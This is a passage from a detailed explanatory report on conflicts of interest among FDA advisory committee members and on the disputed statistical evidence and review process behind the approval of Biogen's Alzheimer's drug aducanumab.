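The public record doesn't show which of these grounds applied. That is common with recusals, because the publication rule covers only people who receive waivers.

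Knopman's tie to Biogen had not made him favorable to its drug. At the meeting he missed, Michael Carome of Public Citizen quoted him as saying that the evidence of any benefit was "terribly weak". The rule thus kept out a critic who had seen the trial from the inside. He was also one of only three voting members whose listed expertise was neurology alone, according to Fierce Biotech. (He later resigned over the approval.)

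The FDA can't sensibly make an exception for someone whose view ran so clearly against the supposed bias, though the exclusion may seem perverse. Officials would have to find out what advisers think of a drug before deciding who may vote on it, and they could then pick the advisers who would give the answer they wanted. A rule based only on ties will sometimes exclude the wrong person, but it's much harder to manipulate.

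### Do ties change votes?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) used transcripts to study all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Recusals were rare, at about 1% of members' appearances.

The researchers compared people with and without ties at 76 meetings that held a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific product. They first recounted the votes without anyone who had a conflict, which was possible for 43 meetings. The margin became less favorable to the drug in 31 of these, more favorable in 8 and stayed the same in 4, but the majority did not change sides in any of them.

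They then compared individuals within the same meeting, excluding unanimous votes. People with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one (relative risk 1.10, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). The difference was clearest for people with ties to a competitor, who should have had a reason to vote against the drug (1.20, 1.12 to 1.28). For people with ties to the sponsor, the estimate was in the opposite direction (0.74, 0.39 to 1.39), but it came from 11 meetings and was too imprecise to support a conclusion. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a generally friendly attitude to the industry.

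Both sides found support for their views in these results. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the agency took the unchanged majorities as proof that its conflict policies worked. But the study period ended just before the case that had worried people most, a February 2005 committee meeting on the heart risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Without the advisers who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

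*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, compared different kinds of ties using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial interest was in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members with no ties (p = 0.03). For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and no other affected company, the odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties (p = 0.005). Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors didn't differ significantly from members with none (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48).

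Odds ratios make these effects sound bigger than they are. Suppose an adviser without ties has a 60% chance of voting for a drug. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises that to 69%, and one of 4.97 raises it to 88%. If one member of a 15-person panel has the weaker tie, the expected number of votes for the drug rises by about a tenth of a vote. So a real bias would seldom change a result unless the committee splits almost evenly, as it did over eteplirsen (7–6), or many members have the same tie, as with the painkillers.

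Neither study can show that the money caused the votes. Companies probably choose advisers who already believe in their approach, and those doctors might have voted for the drug without being paid. For someone who wants an impartial panel, it may not matter much whether the money caused the votes, because a financial tie identifies a likely supporter either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because if ties only reflect existing beliefs, making an adviser sell some shares before the meeting won't change the vote.

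Zhang and colleagues found no association between advisers' conflicts of interest and the FDA's departures from committee recommendations. Joseph Ross, who led the study, told MedCity News that this was surprising given earlier research. But the study measured whether the agency followed the committee, not whether conflicts affected the committee's votes. If conflicted advisers pushed a panel toward approval and the FDA also favored approval, the study would count the case as agreement.

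All of this research concerns ties that existed before the vote. *Hidden conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), published in *Science*, traced later industry payments to 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved from 2008 to 2014. Most received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Forty received more than $10,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

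An adviser who hopes for a consulting contract may have as much reason to please a company as an adviser who already has one. Under the disclosure rules, advisers must report a prospective employer but not payments they merely expect, as BioSpace's *Investigation Examines Big Pharma Payments to FDA Advisers* noted. Still, the investigation doesn't show that companies were rewarding votes. The FDA and drug companies both want leading specialists, so many of these doctors would presumably have received industry money anyway. To measure any reward, one would have to compare them with similar doctors who never served, or compare those who voted yes with those who voted no.

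Some of the strongest evidence linking money to opinion concerns speakers at the open public hearing, who don't vote. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed results for committee members but consistent results for these speakers. Those with financial ties had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony, and some had travelled at the sponsor's expense. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose their ties but doesn't require it, so a committee may hear personal testimony without knowing who paid for the speaker's travel.

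### The patient and consumer seats

Patient and consumer representatives seldom own drug stocks or consult for companies, but many work with advocacy groups, and many of those groups take drug company money. Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 study of votes under the name Pham-Kanter, later studied this problem with a colleague at the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center.

Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings of 12 drug committees from 2013 to 2022. They searched online for the groups each representative was active in that year, then checked those groups' annual reports and websites for donations from drug companies. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the group had received money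 from the sponsor whose product was under review. The representatives often didn't disclose these affiliations at the meeting.

The nervous-system committee had the highest rate for consumer representatives, at 88.9% of its meetings. That figure may reflect only one or two people, since 39 consumer representatives covered 224 meetings across all the committees. The overall rates are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug company donors in any year when they couldn't find any listed.

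The study didn't test whether these representatives voted differently. Kanter told Millman that this was a reasonable question, given how much some patient groups depend on the industry (Millman, 2026, *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups*, a Schaeffer Center summary). A patient with a fatal disease may well want a drug approved whatever its maker has donated, so a future study would have trouble separating that motive from the influence of donations.

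The FDA's draft policy treats active involvement in a sponsor-funded group as an appearance issue, so the agency may have known about some of these ties and authorized them without telling the public. It may also have missed some. The relevant section of the disclosure form, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz recommend a clearer form and publication of the authorizations, and both seem easy.

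### Independence and expertise

The argument for strict rules is that a committee is supposed to give the FDA a view that neither the company nor the agency controls, and advice from people with a stake in the answer is worth less. Lurie and colleagues also argue that it's possible to find people without ties. In their data, seven of 16 committees kept the rate of conflicts at or below 20%, while the highest rate was 51%. They point out that courts dismiss jurors just for reading about a case in the newspaper.

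But unlike a juror, an adviser needs to know the subject. The people who know most about an experimental drug are often those who have tested it, and for a rare disease there may be only a handful of them. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* quotes the consultant Jim DiBiasi asking whether treating ten patients in a trial biases a doctor for or against the drug. Strict conflict-of-interest rules can also leave a panel without the knowledge it most needs. When a committee considered the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar, no cardiologist was on the panel, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict.

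According to an older National Academies report, the legal definition of a conflict had become so broad that it covered virtually every adviser, and the FDA had to consider waivers for almost every meeting. The report added that the constant waivers made the system look compromised. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and lifted the cap in 2012. In the ten fiscal years from 2015, no more than about 4% of participants received waivers in any year, so constant waivers are no longer much of a problem.

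Exclusive ties to the sponsor, especially a seat on its advisory board, are the ties most strongly linked to favorable votes, so there is a good case for almost automatically excluding advisers who have them. A specialist who has worked for five competing companies looks like less of a risk, even though the disclosure form would be longer.

The FDA can also draw on an expert's knowledge without giving the expert a vote. Its waiver template has an option for taking part without voting, and the agency can invite an outsider with ties as a guest speaker if that person discloses them. An investigator could then explain what happened at a trial site and answer questions, but leave the vote to others. The speaker would still influence the people voting, but they would know about the tie when they weighed what they heard.

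### Industry members and the peptide panel

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts. The effect on drug committees was bound to be small. GAO notes that federal law requires committees that advise on new drugs to include a drug industry representative, so the commissioner can't abolish those seats. The representatives also have no vote, and everyone at the meeting knows that they represent the industry.

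A dispute in July 2026 involved members whose role was less clear. The FDA asked a panel whether four peptides should join the list of ingredients that specialized pharmacies may use to prepare medicines for individual patients. Wellness influencers promote these small protein-like molecules for healing, weight loss and other purposes, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favors them. Nobody had rigorously tested the four for their proposed uses, and in 2023 the agency had stopped the pharmacies from making them because of safety concerns.

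The agency posted the meeting materials on 29 June. That day, the Associated Press reported that the panel would include experts who promote peptides (Matthew Perrone, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, 2026). In the week before the meeting, FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

On 23 July the panel voted by narrow majorities to add all four peptides to the list (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). KPV and TB-500 were under review for wound healing, BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis, and MOTs-C for weight loss. The votes didn't lift the restrictions, but they made it more likely that the FDA would.

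Promoting a product isn't necessarily a conflict of interest under the criminal law. An adviser who sells peptides, or owns a clinic that does, has a financial interest in the outcome and would need a waiver. One who only praises them in public may have no financial interest. The main protections are then the test for appearance issues, whose results the FDA keeps confidential, and the power to remove a member for bias. Both depend on the agency that chose the panel, and its leaders may want the same outcome as the promoters.

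Research on conflicts of interest suggests that one or two biased members rarely change a result, but these votes were close enough for one or two members to matter. The votes also gave the FDA outside support for relaxing its own safety restrictions. Without them, the agency would have had to defend that decision alone, on thin evidence.

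## The aducanumab trials and the dispute over what they showed

Biogen stopped both of aducanumab's late-stage trials early because the drug did not seem to be working, but one of them later turned out positive. The FDA's clinical and statistical reviewers disagreed about nearly every step of the analysis.

Aducanumab binds to clumps of amyloid beta, the protein fragment that makes up the plaques, and helps to clear them. It is based on the theory that amyloid starts Alzheimer's disease and leads to damage from a second protein, tau, and to the loss of nerve cells. If so, removing amyloid early should slow a patient's decline. Drugs based on this theory had a poor record in clinical trials. The University of Washington's *Aducanumab Case Study* (2022) lists 244 compounds that failed in Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2014, 26 of them aimed at amyloid.

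Aducanumab removed amyloid plaque. In an early trial called PRIME (Study 103), Biogen gave 165 people a placebo or one of four doses. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) reports that after a year, the highest dose, 10 mg per kg of body weight, had reduced amyloid almost to the level of a negative scan. Patients on that dose also seemed to decline more slowly, but PRIME was too small to confirm this.

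### The design of EMERGE and ENGAGE

Biogen began both late-stage trials in 2015. The company's main published account is *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022). EMERGE (Study 302) treated 1,638 patients and ENGAGE (Study 301) treated 1,647, at a combined 348 sites in 20 countries. The patients were 50 to 85 years old, had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and had plaque on a brain scan. Each had an equal chance of getting a placebo, a low dose or a high dose, by infusion every four weeks.

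The main outcome was the change in score on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB) after 78 weeks. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care. Each area gets 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, so the total runs from 0 to 18, and higher is worse. Patients started at about 2.5 on average. Biogen expected those on placebo to get worse by 2 points, and made the trials large enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 0.5-point difference between drug and placebo.

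About two thirds of the patients carried ApoE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the risk of brain swelling on aducanumab. For safety, the "high dose" was at first 6 mg/kg for carriers and 10 mg/kg for everyone else. In March 2017, after further results from PRIME, Biogen raised the carriers' high dose to 10 mg/kg. Sites took about 18 months to put the change into effect. ENGAGE had enrolled roughly 200 more people than EMERGE by then, so more of its patients spent much of the trial on the lower dose.

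### Why Biogen stopped the trials

A futility analysis is a planned check partway through a trial of whether it is still likely to succeed. Biogen's used conditional power, the probability, given the data so far, that the final result will be statistically significant in the drug's favor. The trials would count as futile if this probability was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The analysis used data up to 26 December 2018, when 49% of EMERGE patients and 57% of ENGAGE patients had been enrolled long enough to reach week 78.

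Conditional power depends on an assumption about how the patients who haven't finished will do. Biogen's plan assumed that the remaining patients in each trial would show the average effect from the two trials combined. That's reasonable if the trials differ only by chance, because the average is then a better estimate than either trial alone. But at the interim check, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE, so the average was close to zero.

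A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose EMERGE was exactly halfway through, and the first half had contributed 1.06 toward the z-score of 1.96 it needed by the end. If the second half is expected to contribute as much, the expected total is 2.12, with a standard deviation of 0.71 from chance variation in the remaining data, and the chance of reaching 1.96 is 59%. If the second half is expected to contribute nothing, the expected total stays at 1.06 and the chance falls to about 10%.

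The 1.06 is chosen to give 59%, the figure Biogen got for EMERGE's high dose when it later repeated the calculation using each trial's own data. For ENGAGE it got 0%. On those figures, the trials would have continued, but Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was stopping both.

Patients had kept coming in for visits until then, and neither they nor the people rating them knew that the analysis had gone badly. The final analysis added these visits, along with patients whom the futility analysis had left out because they joined too late to reach week 78 by the interim cutoff. It had 65% more observations than the interim analysis. In EMERGE the benefit grew from 18% to 22% and became statistically significant, while in ENGAGE the disadvantage shrank from 15% to 2%. According to Dunn (2021), the memo that sets out the reasons for the FDA's decision, the FDA's neurology division and Biogen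 agreed in June 2019 that it would have been better not to declare futility.

Statistically, a company can't manufacture a positive result by ignoring a futility rule, even though it looks suspicious to declare a drug a failure and then announce that it worked. The rule can only stop a trial that might have succeeded, so overriding it restores the false-positive rate the trial would have had without the rule. The early stop did more harm because it left almost half of the patients without a week-78 assessment.

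### The results and what they mean for patients

In EMERGE, the placebo group declined by 1.74 points and the high-dose group by 1.35, a difference of 0.39 points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69), or 22% of the placebo group's decline. In ENGAGE, the placebo group declined by 1.56 points and the high-dose group by 1.59, a difference of 0.03 points, or 2%, in favor of placebo (95% confidence interval from 0.26 points better than placebo to 0.33 points worse).

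| High dose compared with placebo at week 78 | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| CDR-SB (main outcome) | 22% less decline (p = 0.012) | 2% more decline (p = 0.833) |
| MMSE, a short cognitive test | 18% less (p = 0.049) | 3% more (p = 0.811) |
| ADAS-Cog13, a longer cognitive test | 27% less (p = 0.010) | 11% less (p = 0.258) |
| ADCS-ADL-MCI, a scale of daily activities | 40% less (p < 0.001) | 18% less (p = 0.151) |

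The low dose did slightly better than placebo on the CDR-SB in both trials, by 0.26 points in EMERGE and 0.18 in ENGAGE, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A difference of 0.39 points is about 2% of the 18-point scale, but a larger share of the range these patients use, because people this early in the disease score near the bottom. No single patient can improve by 0.39 points, since the smallest step is 0.5. The average could mean that about four in five patients ended up half a point better off than they would have been without the drug, say by having "very mild" memory problems instead of "mild" ones. It could also mean that a few patients benefited a lot and most didn't benefit at all. If decline is steady, patients on the drug were in the same state at week 78 as the placebo group had been about four months earlier.

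Heidebrink and Paulson note that experts haven't agreed on what difference matters to patients, and that one suggested threshold for meaningful decline in mild cognitive impairment is 1 point over a year. That threshold applies to one person's decline, so it isn't directly comparable with a difference between two group averages. Even so, a family could easily fail to notice a benefit of 0.39 points. Lecanemab, a later antibody that also clears amyloid, showed a similar difference of 0.45 points in its large trial.

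### Brain swelling and bleeding

The main risk of aducanumab is amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), changes on brain scans that include swelling (ARIA-E) and small bleeds or the iron deposits they leave behind (ARIA-H). Dunn reports that 41% of patients whose planned dose was 10 mg/kg had some form of ARIA, compared with 10% on placebo. Swelling occurred in 35% of the 10 mg/kg group and 3% of the placebo group, and swelling with signs of bleeding in 21% and 1%. Signs of bleeding without swelling were no more common on the drug than on placebo.

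The risk of swelling depended heavily on the ApoE gene. Among high-dose patients, swelling affected 65% of those with two copies of the ε4 variant, 35% of those with one copy and 20% of those with none. Most cases appeared during the first eight infusions, and 98% went away.

About a quarter of the high-dose patients with ARIA had symptoms, usually headache and sometimes confusion, dizziness or vision problems. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues reported serious ARIA events in about 1.5% of high-dose patients. Across the two trials, eight patients died in the high-dose groups, three in the low-dose groups and five on placebo. The investigators attributed none of the deaths to treatment.

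The worst cases were still serious. Daniel Gibbs, a retired neurologist with two copies of ε4, took part in ENGAGE and developed severe headaches, high blood pressure, seizure-like brain activity and trouble reading. His cognitive scores took six months to recover, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. Gibbs said he wasn't very worried about the side effects and hoped for a trial in people without symptoms. The article also reports that the FDA's statistical reviewer found an unexplained 33% higher risk of falls in EMERGE's high-dose group.

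### One positive trial and its negative twin

The FDA's clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, recommended approval. The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, recommended against it, and senior statisticians agreed with him. The agency's clinical pharmacologists sided with Krudys. Massie used sharp language, which Endpoints News quoted in its headline, *'Biased and misleading'*.

Everyone agreed that ENGAGE was negative. Krudys considered EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" on its own, with PRIME as support, and thought that later analyses explained ENGAGE well enough that it did not detract from EMERGE. Massie replied that the only valid result of a randomized trial comes from the analysis planned in advance. He therefore counted one trial for the drug and one against, and held that later analyses of ENGAGE could not change that. He also objected to giving PRIME more weight than a trial ten times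 its size. Some PRIME patients had started standard Alzheimer's drugs during the study, and when Massie excluded them, the p-value for the benefit rose from 0.04 to 0.1.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, results this far apart would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the drug had the same true effect in both trials. That is unusual but possible, so the difference may be due to chance. Averaging the two high-dose results, weighted by precision, gives a benefit of 0.17 points (95% confidence interval from 0.38 better to 0.04 worse, p = 0.11). Together, the two trials are compatible with either a small benefit or none on the main outcome.

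Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the advisory committee, likewise wanted to adjust EMERGE's p-value for the existence of the other trial. Alzforum reports him as saying that two identical trials of a useless drug would have a 40% chance of giving results this different, with an apparent benefit in one. That figure is far too high if taken literally. But it is roughly the chance that a useless drug would do at least as badly as the high dose did in ENGAGE, so he may have meant the chance of the second result given the first.

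The clinical pharmacologists disagreed. They ran simulations and concluded that the overall pattern across the three trials was practically impossible if aducanumab was no better than placebo. They thought ENGAGE's high-dose result was probably a false negative that came from patients who enrolled before the dose increase.

### The dose change as an explanation

Biogen attributed ENGAGE's result to too few patients having received enough of the drug. The review *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE achieved full dosing. Biogen also found that the ENGAGE patients with the most exposure to 10 mg/kg did about as well as similar patients in EMERGE.

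Those patients were not randomly assigned to high exposure, which weakens the comparison. People who got every planned infusion hadn't had to pause for brain swelling or drop out, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect how fast they decline. Massie pointed to the patients without ε4, who could receive 10 mg/kg from the start. If dose explained the benefit, they should have benefited most, but in EMERGE he found little or no effect in them. Krudys answered that this depended on the data set. Among patients who had time to finish the trial, the benefit was 23% in carriers and 19% in non-carriers.

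The low-dose groups are another problem for Biogen's explanation. The high-dose group in ENGAGE lost about 17% less plaque than the one in EMERGE, which fits with lower exposure. But it still lost more plaque than the low-dose group in either trial, and it did worse than both on the CDR-SB. Lower exposure can explain a smaller benefit, but not why patients who got more of the drug did worse than patients who got less. Dunn called lower exposure a "small but contributing factor".

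Massie's explanation was that EMERGE's placebo group had been unlucky. Its average decline was 1.51 points among patients from before the dose change and 1.75 among those from after it, while the high-dose group's average hardly changed. The drug might have looked better only because the comparison group got worse. Krudys replied that the gap between drug and placebo was almost the same in the two periods, at 0.35 points before and 0.38 after, so the later placebo patients couldn't explain the result.

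Krudys has the better of that exchange, but his figures are awkward for Biogen too. If the benefit was 0.35 points before the dose increase and 0.38 after it, the increase doesn't seem to have done much. (The comparison isn't clean, since patients who joined before the change could move up to the higher dose later.)

Biogen also suggested that a few patients with very rapid decline had ended up in ENGAGE's high-dose group by chance. Leaving out such patients, about 1% of the total, reduces the gap between the trials only from 0.42 points to 0.33.

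### Secondary outcomes and the order of testing

The high dose beat placebo on all three secondary outcomes in EMERGE, and Krudys gave this a lot of weight. Massie didn't accept that these results were statistically significant.

A trial with two doses and four outcomes has many chances to produce a false positive. Researchers usually guard against this by fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure. In EMERGE, the high dose passed on the CDR-SB and the low dose then failed (p = 0.09). Massie read the plan as ending all further tests at that point, while Krudys and Biogen read it as ending only further tests of the low dose.

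Massie calculated that the looser reading could raise the chance of at least one false positive to 9.75%, the combined risk from two independent 5% chances (1 − 0.95²). Krudys put the risk for the secondary outcomes at no more than 10%, or 9% after allowing for overlap between them. They roughly agreed about the size of the risk but disagreed about whether the plan permitted it, though Massie conceded that the plan was "slightly ambiguous".

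Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space*, think he misread it. Their article is the most detailed published defense of the EMERGE result, and they have a business interest in Biogen. All five work at Pentara, which "consults for Biogen" according to an earlier conference presentation by Dickson, Yang and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating the Evidence of Aducanumab Treatment Benefit*. The presentation, which several Biogen employees co-authored, also discloses that Suzanne Hendrix, the last author of the 2023 article, is one of Pentara's owners.

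Their argument is good on this point. The FDA had agreed to the trial plan in 2015, and according to Dickson and colleagues, the plan's main principle was that failure of the low dose shouldn't stop tests of the high dose. It would be odd to throw out results for the most important dose because a weaker dose fell short. But the formal success was fragile. The MMSE was first among the secondary outcomes and passed with a p-value of 0.049. If it had been 0.051, the two much stronger results after it wouldn't have counted.

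How much the extra outcomes add is also disputed. Massie argued that the four scales largely measure the same thing, because a single underlying factor captured 64% of the information in them. Dickson and colleagues replied that the correlations between the scales were only 0.3 to 0.6, so any two share between 9% and 36% of their variation. But all four scales were measured in the same patients. If the high-dose group happened to include more people who would have declined slowly anyway, it would look better on every scale, and only another trial can guard against that.

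### Missing data and unblinding

Because Biogen stopped the trials early, more than 40% of patients in each group of EMERGE had no CDR-SB score at week 78. The main analysis relied on their earlier scores and on the assumption that the missing ones would have followed the same pattern as those of similar patients. Massie thought the patients who had had time to finish were a more reliable group. Among these 953 people, the benefit was still statistically significant, but less clearly so (p = 0.037). The result also held in analyses that made less favorable assumptions about the missing scores.

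This was probably Massie's weakest objection. Missing data are most misleading when patients drop out because they're doing badly, but here most of the data were missing because of a cutoff date. The loss did make the result less certain, and a benefit appeared only at week 78.

ARIA caused a different problem because it could reveal who was receiving the drug. A patient who develops brain swelling has extra scans and may have to pause treatment, and so can guess that the infusions aren't a placebo. Both the patient and the relative who answers the CDR-SB questions may then report more hopefully. Massie noted that the patients with the most ARIA, the ε4 carriers, were also the ones who seemed to benefit.

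Biogen had tried to prevent this by using raters who had no part in patients' care and didn't know about their ARIA. The company also repeated the analysis without any scores recorded after a patient developed ARIA, and the benefit on the CDR-SB rose from 0.39 to 0.57 points. But excluding those scores reduced the number of high-dose patients with a week-78 score from 299 to 172, and the number of placebo patients with one only from 288 to 254. As Massie said, this upsets the balance that randomization had created.

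Swelling was about as common on the high dose in ENGAGE (36%) as in EMERGE (35%), which is a better reason to doubt that unblinding explains the benefit seen in EMERGE. If hopeful answers from unblinded patients had produced that benefit, ENGAGE should have shown one too.

### Did patients who lost more plaque do better?

Both trials showed beyond serious doubt that aducanumab removes plaque, and the FDA later based its approval on that effect. The reviewers disagreed about whether removing plaque helped patients.

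Massie compared individual patients and found no convincing relationship between how much plaque they lost and how much they declined. Krudys and the pharmacologists preferred to compare groups. Across nine groups of treated patients in the three trials, those that lost more plaque on average tended to decline less relative to placebo, except for the high-dose group in ENGAGE. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues later reported modest correlations among individual patients in EMERGE and no apparent ones in ENGAGE.

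The pharmacologists had a fair objection to the individual comparison. The trials randomized the dose, not the amount of plaque removed, so patients who lost a lot of plaque may have differed in other ways from the start. Any benefit might also appear long after the plaque is gone. But nine group averages are very little data, and the largest exception is one of the two groups that mattered most. Treating that group as an outlier assumes the answer to the disputed question. Heidebrink and Paulson add that another antibody, gantenerumab, cleared a similar amount of plaque in its late-stage trials and didn't help patients either.

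### A defense that faults both reviews

Dickson and colleagues, who worked only from public documents, side with Krudys on most of these points. They say Massie's review got several key inferences wrong and that committee members repeated its errors when they explained their votes. They also think the review looked isolated from the clinical review, although the statisticians had no presentation slot at the committee's meeting.

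Their main addition is a test that combines all four outcomes. It averages the z-scores and corrects for the correlation between the outcomes:

Z = z̄ / √[(1 + ρ(k − 1)) / k]

Here z̄ is the average z-score, k is the number of outcomes and ρ is their average correlation, which they set at 0.3. For EMERGE's high dose, z̄ is about 2.63 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.69, so Z is 3.8 and p is 0.0001. They give p = 0.28 for ENGAGE and 0.0003 for both trials together, with 20% less decline on the drug. (Applying the formula to ENGAGE's published results gives about 0.44 instead of 0.28, and about 0.001 for the two trials together. The 2022 presentation, which used patient-level data and left out the MMSE, reported 0.39 and 0.002.)

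These combined p-values are still small, and they are the best argument that aducanumab had some effect. But Biogen's plan named the CDR-SB as the main outcome, and on that scale the two trials together give p = 0.11. A combined test chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one chosen beforehand, particularly when the choice makes this much difference.

Dickson and colleagues criticize Krudys too. They accept that EMERGE was persuasive but say he "went too far" in concluding that ENGAGE didn't meaningfully detract from it. By their estimate, all the later analyses explained less than half of the difference between the trials, perhaps only a third, and the rest has to count against the drug.

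Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reported that the statistical reviewers called for a new trial. David Knopman, the committee member who had recused himself, also called for one, and wrote to the FDA that several hundred patients would be enough if the benefit was truly substantial. Biogen had originally calculated that it needed 450 patients per group to detect a benefit of half a point. Under the same assumptions, detecting a benefit as small as EMERGE's 0.39 points would have taken about 740 per group, or nearly 1,500 in all.

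## What the aducanumab panel was shown, what it was asked and how it voted

By the time the advisory committee met on 6 November 2020, some of the FDA staff presenting the evidence had spent more than a year analyzing it with Biogen and had written the main briefing document with the company. The panel still rejected most of their case, but it could vote only on the questions the FDA asked.

### The working group

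Two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research, Alfred Sandrock, spoke to Billy Dunn of the FDA at a neurology conference in Philadelphia and told him about some of the findings. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June 2019, the two sides agreed to do further analyses together in a "working group".

FDA staff set out five possible conclusions at that meeting. They might find that the drug didn't work or that Biogen needed to run another trial. They might grant full approval based on EMERGE, with ENGAGE either as support or "understood well enough to be dismissible". Or they might grant accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid.

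The group started work on 2 July. The minutes appear in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of FDA documents (Aduhelm was aducanumab's brand name). A small team from the FDA and Biogen, including the FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, would talk twice a week and update Dunn and Biogen's Samantha Budd Haeberlein weekly. The minutes call for "scientific rigor and equipoise", which means staying open about whether the drug works. They also say that the team "should feel proud to be driving this endeavor forward", which is hard to combine with equipoise.

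The same committees' staff report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges from July 2019 to July 2020. (Its categories add up to 118: 45 working-group meetings with Dunn and Budd Haeberlein, seven without them, and 66 other calls and emails.) The true total is unknown. Biogen kept the records of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the FDA, which didn't archive them all. There was no official record of the 66 other calls and emails. The health department's inspector general found only five meetings from that year in the drug's administrative file (*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025).

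The group first tried to "virtually complete" the trials, using models to fill in the visits that never happened, so that it could judge whether the early stop had ruined the data. The FDA's statisticians took part in this. The group then examined why ENGAGE had failed, and from about October 2019 the statisticians took little part in its analyses. Massie said the neurology division told the statisticians they were no longer needed. The clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, said the statisticians hadn't engaged with this kind of exploratory work and were possibly uncomfortable with it.

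Biogen reasoned in these analyses that if the drug worked, patients in ENGAGE who resembled those who did well in EMERGE should have done well too. The FDA's neurology staff considered this a real test, because a failure would have weakened the case for EMERGE. But people who already know the results can define "resembled" in many ways, and some of those definitions will probably give the hoped-for answer by chance. Michael Gold, the committee's industry representative, later said he would have liked to see the opposite exercise, in which analysts assume that ENGAGE was right and look for what made EMERGE falsely positive. Massie did something like this in his review when he asked whether EMERGE's placebo group had been unlucky.

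In September 2019, Massie told a meeting of FDA statisticians that the drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. The neurology reviewers weren't there. The next month, the FDA told Biogen that the evidence best fitted the two options for full approval, or a mix of them. So two parts of the agency had reached opposite conclusions a year before the committee met, and there is no evidence that they discussed the disagreement at the time.

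Much of this account comes from an internal review by the FDA's Office of Medical Policy. The head of the drug center ordered it after Public Citizen and several committee members questioned the agency's objectivity. The office finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval, and the public didn't see its report until the House committees released it in December 2022.

The internal review found that the collaboration with Biogen "exceeded the norm in some respects" but found no evidence that it was inappropriate. It gave weight to the need for an Alzheimer's treatment, the puzzling data, and Dunn's view that EMERGE might be "a home run". The House committees' staff objected that the FDA had agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analyses needed to interpret the results.

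There is a reasonable case for working closely with a company on data this confusing, but it's harder to defend having the same officials help develop an explanation for a failed trial and then judge whether it is convincing. Because so many of the contacts went unrecorded, the lack of evidence of anything improper is less reassuring. Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen's BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) proposed that after such a collaboration, different staff should review the application to market the biological drug (the BLA). This would restore some distance, but the review would lose the staff who knew the data best.

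### The joint briefing document

The FDA and the sponsor normally write separate briefing documents, but for aducanumab they wrote a joint one. The agency had used this format nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Its cancer office had introduced it in 2019 to reduce repetition, after asking its advisers for feedback on the plan. Staff there said in the internal review that they would hesitate to use it when FDA reviewers disagreed among themselves.

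The main part of the document was 139 pages long. Most sections began with "The Applicant's Position", followed by a box headed "The FDA's Position" that was between a sentence and a page long. According to Public Citizen, the FDA endorsed what Biogen had written in most of these boxes. Biogen's summary of EMERGE took up 18 pages, and the summary of ENGAGE took up four. In the box after the EMERGE summary, the FDA called the results "highly persuasive". Krudys's favorable review came afterwards as an appendix. Massie's critical review came last, starting at page 246, and was listed in the table of contents only as "Appendix 2".

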